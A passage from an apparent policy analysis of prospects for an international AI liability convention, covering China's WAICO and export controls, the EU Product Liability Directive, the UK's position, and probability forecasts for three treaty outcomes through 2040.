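China has no cap on AI liability to defend, so its low nuclear caps would not have to carry over to AI. Its general civil law applies to AI and mostly requires victims to prove fault. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a chatbot's false answer about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user could not rely on strict liability for defective goods. Joining a convention with strict liability would therefore mean a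 significant change to Chinese law.

China is much more active on international AI governance than it has ever been on nuclear liability. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, as well as Brazil, Ethiopia and others listed in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organization is outside the United Nations system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

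WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and beneficial, safe and fair AI; none concerns compensation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South and offered 5,000 training places over five years. China gains influence from such offers and can control their cost, but the cost of a treaty that let people in Jakarta or Addis Ababa claim against a Chinese developer would be unknown.

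The same states could also use WAICO to ask for more. Most of them use foreign AI models, and China would find it awkward to refuse them outright in an organization it founded. If China ever backs an AI liability text, it will probably be drafted at WAICO, with modest sums and voluntary contributions. There is no sign of such a draft yet.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 might also make it harder for China to join. According to AsiaOne, they cover 23 AI technologies and the overseas deployment of restricted models, but exempt technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign court hearing a claim over a restricted model might order the developer to disclose how the model works, which China might not allow. Sending all claims to Chinese courts would avoid this problem for China but create a worse one for foreign victims. Since Chinese developers publish many of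 their best models, China would have a strong reason to want open-weight models left out of the treaty.

Talks between China and the United States have not covered liability. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two presidents had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

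The incident channel is the most concrete result. It could help victims, who cannot claim compensation for an accident that nobody reports. But it is weak evidence that the states will agree on liability, because China's treaty duty to warn of nuclear accidents never led to a liability agreement.

### The European Union

The EU has the strictest AI liability law of the four, the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective system kills or injures someone, damages personal property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer is liable without proof of fault. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

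The EU's old product liability directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, at no less than €70 million. The new directive removed that option. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU, so they may not need to sue in a Chinese or American court.

Europeans would therefore give something up by joining a convention that capped liability and sent claims to the host state's courts. Austria has a similar complaint about the nuclear conventions, but the EU, unlike Austria, has a market large enough to influence foreign companies.

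The directive leaves gaps that a treaty could fill. Only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot claim for damage to property used solely for work. In the earlier example of a faulty update, patients harmed in a hospital could use the directive, but the hospital and the power companies could not recover their own losses under it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped them by making fault easier to prove for companies as well as people. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, so businesses that suffer losses must rely on national law. The withdrawal also shows how hard it is for European governments to agree among themselves on AI liability, even when a proposal includes no fund, insurance requirement or strict liability.

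EU law can accommodate an AI liability treaty. The Product Liability Directive already excludes nuclear damage covered by conventions that member states have ratified. Drafters of an AI convention could also let the EU itself become a party, as the Montreal Convention does, to avoid the kind of delay that EU rules caused for the 2004 Paris protocol.

### The United Kingdom and states that mainly use AI

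The United Kingdom has no general law on liability for AI. Its main statute on defective products dates from 1987, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing it partly because of AI. But Britain has one AI rule that resembles the nuclear system. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

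Britain usually joins liability treaties. It belongs to those on space, air and oil, as well as to the Paris Convention and the CSC, although it joined the CSC 28 years after its adoption. It would probably join an AI convention that other states had already made work. But it has little reason to join first, because it hopes to attract AI companies and is home to Google DeepMind.

Guterres argued in Shanghai that a "handful of countries" should not govern AI, and states with no leading developers have the most to gain from a guaranteed claim. But their governments have been asking for other things, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that international AI meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. A government trying to persuade a developer to build a data centre is unlikely to start by demanding strict liability.

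This could change after a serious accident. Tran suggests that extreme stakes might open a short window in which governments cooperate because none can cope alone. Large oil spills offer some support, since they led to both the original oil spill conventions and the American act. But that act, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, was a national law, so an accident could also lead a state to legislate alone.

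### Three possible outcomes

The default outcome is no treaty. American victims would then rely on state tort law and perhaps a new federal act, Europeans on the EU's Product Liability Directive, and everyone else on whatever they could recover through their own courts. UNIDROIT might publish principles that make national laws more alike. Large developers could accept this outcome as long as foreign claims stayed small.

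A treaty among states that use AI could work without the United States, as the oil conventions do. Under those conventions, a large tanker cannot enter a member's port without proof of insurance, whatever flag it flies. An AI treaty would require proof of insurance before a developer could sell access to a leading model in a member state. Victims would claim where the harm happened, and the state hosting the developer would not have to do anything.

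Victims in member states could recover more under such a treaty than under a worldwide one. In the earlier example, $4 billion of the $5 billion in damage was outside the United States. Suppose member states suffered $3 billion of that and had required $1 billion of insurance reserved for damage on their territory. Their victims would recover a third of their losses from the insurer, compared with a fifth if victims everywhere shared the same $1 billion. Other states would get nothing from this insurance, which would give them a reason to join.

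Three conditions seem necessary. The EU or a group of comparable markets has to take part, because a developer can ignore a small market. Insurers have to sell the cover. Members have to accept the risk that a developer withdraws its best models or that Washington retaliates, which is the hardest condition to meet at present. The tanker rule works partly because oil companies have no other way to deliver to a port, but open-weight models can reach users without any sale that a government could stop.

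A treaty with exemptions for the main powers would follow the model of the CSC. To join, the United States would need a compensation law already in force, a president who wanted the treaty, and developers worried enough about foreign claims to lobby for it. China would also need concessions, probably the exclusion of open-weight models and the freedom to set its own contribution.

Unlike the CSC, an AI convention might have to make exceptions for both of the main host states, neither of which guarantees victims any sum today. Those exceptions could cover most of the accidents the treaty was meant to deal with. The treaty might still be worth having if it set a minimum sum, required courts to treat foreign and domestic victims equally, and let each host state decide how to raise the money.

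The evidence strongly favours the first outcome for at least the next ten years. No government has proposed a convention, and the nuclear treaties were slow even when governments wanted them. The Paris Convention took eight years from adoption to entry into force, and the 1963 Vienna Convention took 14. If talks on AI began in 2028 and lasted about seven years, like those for the 1997 texts, governments would adopt a convention around 2035, and it might enter into force in the 2040s.

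At the end of 2040, there is roughly an 85% chance that no liability convention covering the leading developers' models will be in force, a 10% chance that a treaty of user states will be, and a 5% chance that one including the United States or China on special terms will be. These estimates are judgments, and fourteen years is a long time to forecast when AI is changing so fast. A treaty of user states is more likely than one that includes the United States or China because it needs fewer governments to change their minds, and because the EU could build on its strict liability for software, which takes effect next week.

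A catastrophic accident with most of its victims abroad would raise both of the smaller figures, as would a foreign judgment large enough to make American developers ask their own government for protection. A federal act that guaranteed victims a fixed sum would mainly make the third outcome more likely, because the United States would then have a law worth exempting.
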